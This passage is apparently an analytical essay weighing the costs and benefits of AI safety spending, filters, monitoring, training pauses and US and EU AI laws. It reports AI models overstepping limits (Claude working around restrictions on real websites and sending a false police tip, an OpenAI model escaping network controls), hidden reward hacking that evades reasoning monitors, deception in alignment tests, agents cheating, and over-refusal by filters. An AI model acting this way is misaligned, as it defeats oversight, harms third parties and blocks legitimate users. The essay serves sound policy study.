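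The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures, and the best AI method outperformed the best human one on all seven.

The contest favored the AI agents. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150, so luck raised its score. The monitors also caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs. Even so, the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers received. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the computing needed for training.

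Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because public tests already existed for them. They contrast these failures with problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, or supervising a system that is better at the task than its supervisors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much important alignment research involves problems of the second kind, and that AI systems working on them could produce convincing results containing errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then release a dangerous model believing they had made it safe. Spending more on automated research of this kind could therefore increase the risk.

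Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for telling whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

Nobody has published a breakdown of AI safety spending by problem, so we can't tell how little goes to problems other than lying and flattery. The many tests for those two suggest that researchers have given them plenty of attention, and funders and companies would naturally favour work that shows results, but this is weak evidence about money. EPA's staff had the same difficulty with air pollutants in 1987, when they could not tell which were the worst and which were only the best studied.

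### Too small a total or a bad division

A safety budget can be too small, badly divided, or both, and the remedies differ. The example below compares three possible grants of $1 billion, using invented effects and, as before, counting only American lives.

| Grant of $1 billion | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grant for measurable failures | 1 in 1 million | 340 | $2.9 million |
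| Second grant for measurable failures | 0.1 in 1 million | 34 | $29 million |
| First grant for hard-to-measure problems | 0.5 in 1 million | 170 | $5.9 million |

If funders have $1 billion and spend it all on measurable failures, they have divided it well, but the total is too small, because work on hard-to-measure problems would also be worth its cost at a VSL of $14.2 million. If they have $2 billion, the total is right, but spending it all on measurable failures saves 374 lives when a better division could save 510. An official who looked only at the second grant for measurable failures would see $29 million per life and wrongly conclude that the world spends too much on AI safety.

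The agents' low cost makes this mistake more likely. When a few thousand dollars of computing can do what used to take a team of specialists, fewer people are needed to work on the measurable failures, and it makes sense to move the rest to problems that AI can't yet be trusted with. A funder who judges grants by improvements in test scores would instead favor work on the measurable failures, because the agents will keep producing those improvements. AI companies could make the question easier to settle by publishing how much compute and staff time they give to each kind of safety problem, including those where they have no progress to report.

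## What do AI safeguards cost, and what new risks do they create?

Safeguards use computing power, delay releases and lead AI companies to turn away customers. Filters that block dangerous requests are the best-measured safeguard. Anthropic's have become much cheaper to run since 2025, although AI models still refuse some legitimate work in biology. Companies have published far less about the cost of more drastic measures, such as pausing training or removing dangerous material from a model's training data.

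### When misuse is rare

A filter scores each request, or the model's answer to it, for how dangerous it looks, and blocks anything above a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a problem called over-refusal. Harmful and harmless requests are hard to separate because they can share a topic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a freely available filter, explains that cyber abuse, for example, covers both attacks and legitimate work like defensive analysis and journalism.

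When misuse is rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless requests. If a share p of all requests is harmful, and the filter blocks a share s of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones, then

harmless requests blocked per harmful one stopped = f(1 − p) / (s·p).

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The table shows three possible thresholds, with invented figures.

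| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful stopped | Extra harmless blocked per extra harmful stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (s = 80%, f = 0.01%) | 80 | 100 | 1.3 | – |
| Medium (s = 95%, f = 0.05%) | 95 | 500 | 5.3 | 27 |
| Strict (s = 99%, f = 0.5%) | 99 | 5,000 | 51 | 1,125 |

Moving from the medium to the strict threshold stops only four more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones. Overall, the strict threshold blocks 51 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, which might be acceptable for a filter against weapons. If only one request in a million were harmful, that ratio would rise to about 5,000 to one.

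Whether the last step is worthwhile depends on what the filter guards against. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $5 of someone's time, stopping one more harmful request costs about $5,600. At a VSL of $14.2 million, that is worth paying if blocking the request has at least a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing a death. For a weapon that could kill 1,000 people, a 1 in 2.5 million chance of preventing an attack is enough. A filter against rude jokes prevents too little harm to justify the same threshold.

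However, blocking a request does not necessarily prevent an attack, because the person may find the information elsewhere or may never have been able to use it. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many attacks these filters have prevented, so developers measure how often people or programs get past the filters in tests.

### Anthropic's filters become cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a filtered model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their reports contained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unrestricted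 model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

An improved version of one safeguard raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safety training from 86 percent to below 5 percent.

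Part of this improvement came from narrower coverage, because the version with 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals guarded only against chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's longer list of weapons, it wrongly flagged about 1.74 percent of traffic, still far below 44 percent. The newer filters also did better on a sample of the contest's attacks, although nobody in the contest had designed attacks against them.

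Sharma and colleagues also tested the filters one at a time, so we can check for tunnel vision by comparing how much each one helped. On a sample of prompts from the contest, a model with ordinary safety training but no filter gave a harmful answer about 14 percent of the time. Filtering the requests cut this to 2 percent, and filtering the answers as well cut it to 0.5 percent. The first filter stopped about 12 harmful answers per 100 attempts, and the second only 1.5.

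The researchers set the thresholds by capping false alarms and then looking for the settings that stopped the most attacks. One cap allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals in a set of ordinary conversations. This method limits over-refusal, but it doesn't establish whether the caps are at the right level. A company might accept more refusals if it thought an attack would be catastrophic, or no extra refusals if it thought its model contained no dangerous knowledge.

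A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the older design with three newer ones. In the table below, a "serious weakness" is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Filter design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals per million real queries |
|---|---|---|---|
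| Older design, which checks requests and answers separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 730 |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 380 |
| The same, with a cheaper filter in front of it | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 360 |
| The same, with a first check built into the model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 500 |

Reading requests and answers together raised the computing cost by half, and testers found serious weaknesses about half as often. The later designs kept most or all of that protection and cut the cost by more than 97 percent. The newest one first runs a simple check on calculations the model is already making, which adds almost no computing, and sends only the most suspicious 5.5 percent of traffic to a filter that needs more. If the older design added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, the newest adds about 0.8 percent. *Exstill* (2026), a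 paper on AI chips, cites Anthropic's own similar estimate of roughly 1 percent.

In Cunningham and colleagues' like-for-like comparison, the newest design refused 0.05 percent of queries and the older design 0.073 percent, a fall of only about a third. They also contrast the 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, which suggests a sevenfold improvement. The 2025 figure counts conversations and the 2026 figure counts queries, which may explain some of the difference. The newest design also refuses 140 more queries per million than the design immediately before it. These rates do not separate wrongly refused queries from rightly refused ones, although *Exstill* presents the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries.

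The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, with roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Specialists outside the contest also found ways round the third design in the table, with substantial effort. The newest design is probably safer than the oldest, but we would need more testing to know by how much.

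Even so, anyone who rejected these filters in early 2025 for adding nearly a quarter to computing costs would have been wrong within a year. The price forecasts for sulphur dioxide permits also turned out too high.

### Who gets refused?

A filter can have a low average refusal rate and still refuse a small group of users often. Suppose it refuses 500 of a million queries. If 1,000 of the million come from scientists who study toxins, and 400 of the refusals are theirs, then the filter refuses 40 percent of those scientists' queries and about 0.01 percent of everyone else's. These numbers are invented, but Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

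*BioFirewall* (2026) provides some direct measurements for biology. It tested whether AI models could help catch dangerous designs by having them screen 100 harmless biological sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins.

| Model | Refused to screen, toxin stand-ins | Refused to screen, harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
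| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the dangerous sequences than Claude Sonnet 5 and half as many of the harmless ones. Better judgement can therefore reduce both misuse and over-refusal, whereas moving a threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. But the task in this test was itself a safety check, so a model that refused to examine a toxin made nobody safer and left the screening system with one fewer chance to catch it.

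The same thing can happen in content moderation, where people use AI models to decide whether a post breaks a website's rules. *GMP* (2026) reports that GPT-oss 20B, a small model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, failed to respond to more than 90 percent of the items in most tests. The paper attributes this to strong safety training, but most of the failures were empty replies, so some may have had a technical cause.

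Both tests used prepared items instead of following scientists at work. How much over-refusal hinders people in each profession depends on how often they meet a refusal and what they do next. A biologist who rephrases the question loses a minute, while one who abandons an experiment may lose much more. Someone who switches to a model with weaker safeguards may lose nothing, but in that case the filter hasn't protected anyone. No AI company seems to have published figures on how often these things happen. Evidence about security researchers is even scarcer, because Anthropic's two papers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

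One remedy is "trusted access", in which a company vets certain users and lets them do work that it would block for others. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists such a scheme, the Fairwind Program. By the formula above, if vetting makes misuse ten times rarer in a group, the same threshold blocks about ten times as many harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so a looser threshold is appropriate. However, a dishonest member of the group would face weaker safeguards than an anonymous user does.

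### Monitoring, and a penalty that backfired

Monitoring AI agents takes more computing power than filtering chat. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The design resembles Anthropic's, with detectors that use little computing power checking everything and passing suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more. But OpenAI's investigators look for data theft, sabotage and unauthorised access over long sequences of actions, which takes more work than detecting a question about nerve gas.

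OpenAI told a reporter that it would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, but eWeek expects the cost to reduce the company's profit margins. The 20 percent may fall, as the cost of Anthropic's filters did. Outsiders can't calculate a cost per incident prevented until OpenAI publishes how many serious incidents the system catches.

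Monitoring of this kind depends partly on what models write down while they reason. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a different safeguard can interfere with it. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning a good score without doing the task as intended. The model openly discussed 61 percent fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

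A monitor that relied only on the written reasoning would have missed about one in nine shortcuts without the penalty and more than one in three with it. This would be a bad trade even if the total number of shortcuts fell somewhat, because engineers can't correct shortcuts they don't detect. The penalty created a countervailing risk by weakening another safeguard. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

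The result does not show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since training may only have made it less likely to mention shortcuts. The hidden shortcuts may also have been harmless in themselves. Google's percentages do not measure how much damage the shortcuts could do, which is needed to judge the size of the new risk. The warning still applies to any company that trains a model against its own monitor, because a drop in detected problems could mean either better behaviour or worse detection.

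### Moonshot removes hacking material

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model in its size class. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own computers. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can't monitor how they use it or take it back, so it has to reduce the danger before release. Moonshot did so by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training.

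Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this cut lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. An attacker whose tasks resembled those in the test would fail twice as often but still succeed about four times out of five. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so the safeguard cancelled only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

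Most of the risk remained after Moonshot removed the hacking material, so it was hardly chasing the last trace. The more natural criticism is that it removed too little. Whether it should remove more depends on how that would affect the model's other abilities, since people who defend computer systems need many of the same skills as attackers. Moonshot says the model rivals the best American ones at coding, which suggests that the removal did not ruin it. Measuring the loss would require comparing versions of the model with and without the hacking material on ordinary defensive work, and no one seems to have published such a comparison.

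Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until it released the weights. The jump from 33 to 81 percent is a larger concern, because if each new model gains far more than its developer removes, the same safeguard will leave a greater danger each time.

### Anthropic disconnects its tests

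On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Depending on the case, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data behind an access restriction, or ran commands on a server with a security flaw. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the known cases to be minimal, and much less severe than that of incidents it had reported in July and September, but it still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

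In most of the cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The same habit could do serious damage in a more capable model, so the response may not be the overreaction it looks like when judged by the harm already done. Anthropic was also slow to notice. Fortune (2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, reports that in July a Claude model sent false information about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, but objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. If Anthropic finds small incidents this late, it can't be confident that it has found all the large ones.

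Anthropic had a narrower measure available. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system Anthropic built after the more serious incidents, which blocks an action before it takes effect if a model seems to be attacking or escaping its test environment. The system also responds when a model unexpectedly gains internet access. It may not have stopped the police tip, though, because a model with permission to use the internet can fill in a form without escaping from anything. Suspending access therefore probably added some protection.

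The suspension makes Anthropic's tests a poorer guide to how Claude behaves on the live internet, where customers still use it. If the suspension lasted, Anthropic could learn less about the habit that worried it, while the risk continued outside the laboratory. Realistic copies of websites would solve much of this problem, but they take time to build and can't include everything a model might find online. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many evaluations it had to stop or change, or how much less its offline tests detect. The suspension is easiest to defend as a temporary measure while the company improves its controls.

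### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's responses were the most expensive. In August 2026, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. This followed a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to research, but gave no figure.

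Suppose the delays cost $500 million. By the previous section's calculation, which counts only American lives, the pause would be worth that cost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about one in ten million. Nobody knows whether it did. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first, which suggests that the pause's restrictions had also slowed some of that research.

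A second pause began the next month. On September 20, a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links the pause to AI agents' unexpected behaviour towards government websites. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until October 1.

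A low estimate of the remaining risk stops being a reason to continue once that estimate has proved badly wrong. OpenAI had argued that its training was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, which turned out to be false. That error mattered more than the model's conversation with a chatbot, which was a trivial harm. Nobody would halt a major company's research for 11 days just to prevent another such conversation. The cleanup crew at Kingston made a similar error when it expected 300 drums and found 3,000.

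The harder choice was whether to pause everything else as well as stopping the one run. The wider pause made sense while other runs might have had the same gap, which OpenAI could not rule out until it had checked. It would have made much less sense once engineers had closed the gap and tested the repair, and the pause ended soon afterwards. OpenAI has not published how much training time it lost or whether its checks found similar gaps elsewhere, and knowing both would help a good deal in judging whether the wider pause was worthwhile.

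Some of the changes are lasting. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI will no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from OpenAI, says that the company's strongest models now test the barriers continually and that staff can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Such quick, targeted stops could reduce the resources needed to handle future incidents. OpenAI also argues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before they continue frontier training.

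OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to poor results in alignment tests, including more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. These are faults in the product itself, so withholding it was more like refusing to sell a car with bad brakes than removing a last small risk.

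Shelving GPT-6.1 probably had only a modest downside, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore seems to have prevented a decline in alignment more than it brought an improvement. Without test scores for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell how large the decline would have been.

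Any company that slows down also risks falling behind its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic might release models on different schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had said days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. If customers leave a cautious company for a careless one, the caution may not reduce the total risk. OpenAI's August pause in training lasted only two weeks, but when it ended, the largest planned run and many other training and testing jobs were still on hold. New models may therefore have been delayed by more than two weeks, and nobody seems to have published figures on whether OpenAI lost any customers as a result.

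## Do AI safety laws ask for too much or too little?

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how far to take these measures, and no American state law sets a level of safety that an AI model must reach. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish their own safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Available estimates put the cost of such duties well below 1 percent of a covered company's revenue, so the laws hardly require companies to remove the last trace of a risk. More plausibly, they require too little, although New York has created an office that could one day require too much paperwork.

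### Duties to publish and report

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release each new model.

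SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

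The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of this. The Illinois act adds a yearly audit by an independent firm.

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and has stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk". New models have had to comply since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce the rules for another year, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers can follow a Code of Practice or comply in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The table below lists the code's reporting deadlines, taken from *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

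| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (frameworks and audits from 2028) | August 2, 2025 (enforcement from August 2, 2026) |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 10 days under the code |
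| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | Officials can demand access to a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Required level of safety | None | None | None | No fixed level, but developers must reduce systemic risks |

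An earlier version of New York's law set a safety standard by banning the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), but the final text omits the ban.

### Developers set their own standard

If a law holds companies to their own safety frameworks without requiring a particular level of safety, a cautious company can break it by doing what a less cautious one does legally. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to test each new model for six weeks, and another promises one week. If both test for two weeks, only the first has broken the law. It can avoid this by weakening its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

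The Illinois audits won't solve this problem. Auditors will see unredacted documents and assess the developer's internal controls, but they will mainly check whether the company has done what the law and its own framework require. METR criticized the quality of Anthropic's evidence because its methods could not confidently rule out misalignment, and a company could pass a compliance audit with evidence that deserves the same criticism.

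The fines are also too small to enforce a promise that is expensive to keep. If following a framework meant a pause that cost $500 million, a fine of $1 million or even $3 million would hardly affect the decision whether to pause. Fines work better against failing to file a report, because writing the report costs less than the fine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft that would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, which would matter more if a violation lasted for months.

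Incident reports may come too late to prevent much harm. In all three states, developers generally have to report an incident only if it has already caused death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers probably would not have to report the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, or the OpenAI model's unauthorised conversation with a chatbot. Yet regulators could learn from such near misses that a company's controls are failing.

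The duty to publish lets outsiders check what companies say about safety, and the laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. These rules make a weak safety programme harder to hide, but they don't require a company to improve it.

### Who is exempt?

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish basic information about its models and report critical incidents. But the fines in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller one faces no fine if it fails to do either. New York also exempts universities in the state when they do academic research.

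A company that stays below the computing threshold has no duties under these laws, however dangerous its model is. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risks, which might require another law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California and New York put duties only on model developers, whereas an earlier California bill would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

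The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The think tank interface estimated that it would cover about 33 models, although the code's safety chapter was meant to apply to 5 to 15 companies at a time. These numbers may not conflict, because one company can have several models.

### How much does compliance cost?

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from a group that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding EU draft then under discussion. It assumed that a company would need five extra staff for at least three months per model, plus outside evaluators, technical documents and a quality management system. It put the total at about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, or 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build it, and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶, or 0.07 percent of the investment.

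These percentages are low partly because the investment includes chips that a company can reuse for later models. At 10²⁵ operations, compliance would cost about €1 million, or 0.42 percent of the investment. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. If training costs €50 million, compliance adds 2 percent. The estimate also leaves out the cost of fixing any dangers that the tests reveal, which could be much larger.

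A critic of the New York bill produced an even lower estimate. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read an earlier, stricter version and estimate the work involved. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $150 an hour, the first year would cost $160,000 to $420,000, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest "large" developer.

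Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable. It may equally show that language models are poor at estimating them. Even if the true cost were ten times the highest estimate, it would still be below 1 percent of $500 million.

Germany's statistical office has estimated the cost of complying with a different part of the EU law, which covers "high-risk" AI systems, including some medical and hiring software. It expected compliance to cost roughly $600,000 per system at first and $100,000 a year afterwards. That could be a heavy burden for a small software company, but it is little help in estimating the cost to a frontier developer.

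Suppose ten frontier developers each spend $2 million a year on complying with state laws, for a total of $20 million. At a VSL of $14.2 million, 50 deaths count as a loss of $710 million. The laws would be worth their cost if they prevented one such incident about every 35 years, or if they lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed every American by one in 240 million.

Nobody knows whether published frameworks achieve either. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law may add little benefit, though it also adds little cost.

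### The complaint about overlapping laws

Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws conflict. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three laws "substantially harmonized" and calls the result a de facto national standard. The second view fits the texts better, because the three states define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline too.

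Some duplication remains. A large developer must renew its disclosure statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and both states charge developers for the cost of running the scheme. Each state can accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, but the laws don't provide for accepting reports made to another state. Adding such a provision would save paperwork without reducing anyone's protection.

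Delay is a weaker objection to the state laws, because developers don't have to wait for approval and can publish the required documents on the day they release a model. The EU can order a model's recall, so a dispute there could cost much more than the paperwork. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage still judged the EU code's most demanding requirements mostly feasible for big companies.

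Anthropic supported SB 53, while several industry groups opposed it or asked for changes, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic's support suggests that at least one developer thought the burden was manageable, although a company with an established safety team may also gain from rules that cost its rivals more.

Rinehart also argues that laws on AI models target the wrong obstacle, because a terrorist who wants a biological or chemical weapon mainly lacks the materials. If so, controls on those materials might save more lives for the same money. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no rare materials, and it does not apply to a model that escapes its developer's control.

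### Could these laws lead to tunnel vision?

The older agencies were prone to tunnel vision when they were responsible for one kind of hazard, could not weigh costs against benefits, and had the power to tighten their own standards. OSHA, for example, met the last two conditions when it regulated toxic substances.

California meets none of them. Its emergency services office collects the incident reports among many other duties. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. Developers may consider cost when they write their frameworks. Illinois gives the work to its emergency management agency, which can also recommend changes but cannot set a safety standard.

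New York comes closer to the conditions for tunnel vision, because it is creating an office, funded by developers, whose only task is to carry out the RAISE Act. The office can require further reports or publications that it decides would improve safety and transparency. It may consider the cost but doesn't have to. If it goes too far, it will probably demand reports that nobody reads, since the law gives it no power to require ever safer models. Comparing the staff time each new report takes with what officials have learned from it would help prevent this.

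Best practice could also gradually become compulsory, as it has in British nuclear power. The state laws require frameworks to explain how developers incorporate industry-wide best practice. A cautious auditor in Illinois might criticise a company for omitting something its rivals do, and the company might then add it whether or not it helped. But developers are also free to narrow their promises, so standards could become either stricter or looser.

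The European Commission has more power than the states because it can change the computing threshold, demand access to models, and order recalls. But the AI Office deals with many kinds of harm, and the duty to reduce systemic risks, unlike OSHA's duty, does not require going as far as feasible.

Congress may override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft would do this for three years, and that a safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

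The Senate's approach would address the main weakness of the state laws but would also make excessive caution more likely. Officials would take the blame if they let through a model that caused a disaster, but few people would notice the benefits of a model they had blocked. A duty of care can allow for weighing costs, since courts commonly ask whether a precaution was reasonable. Congress could reduce the risk of excessive caution by requiring officials to weigh the costs of blocking a model against the benefits before they block it.

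### Do the laws target the largest risks?

All three state laws focus on the most severe harms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Whether these harms are also the largest risks depends on how likely they are. A 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed every American would mean 3.4 million expected deaths, far more than any plausible number from everyday accidents with AI. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion would expect 0.34 deaths and have good reason to worry more about accidents with medical software.

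The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents. If faulty AI advice killed one person in each of 1,000 incidents, it would kill about 20 times as many people as the smallest incident that counts. Other laws, such as those on medical devices and product safety, may cover such harm, so a narrow AI law doesn't prove that the government is ignoring it.

Europe's broader law covers more everyday uses of AI, but Europe has postponed many of those rules. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Europe did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, so it is enforcing its rules on the most powerful models before most of its rules on AI in areas such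 as medicine and hiring.

SB 53 does not rank AI harms or compare them with the effort devoted to each, the way EPA's staff did for environmental hazards in 1987. Its yearly review covers which models and companies the law should apply to, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Officials in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their state's law in yearly reports due from 2028 and 2029. They could use those reports to compare AI hazards, but they would need more evidence than incident reports provide, because those will mostly leave out near misses and small, frequent harms.
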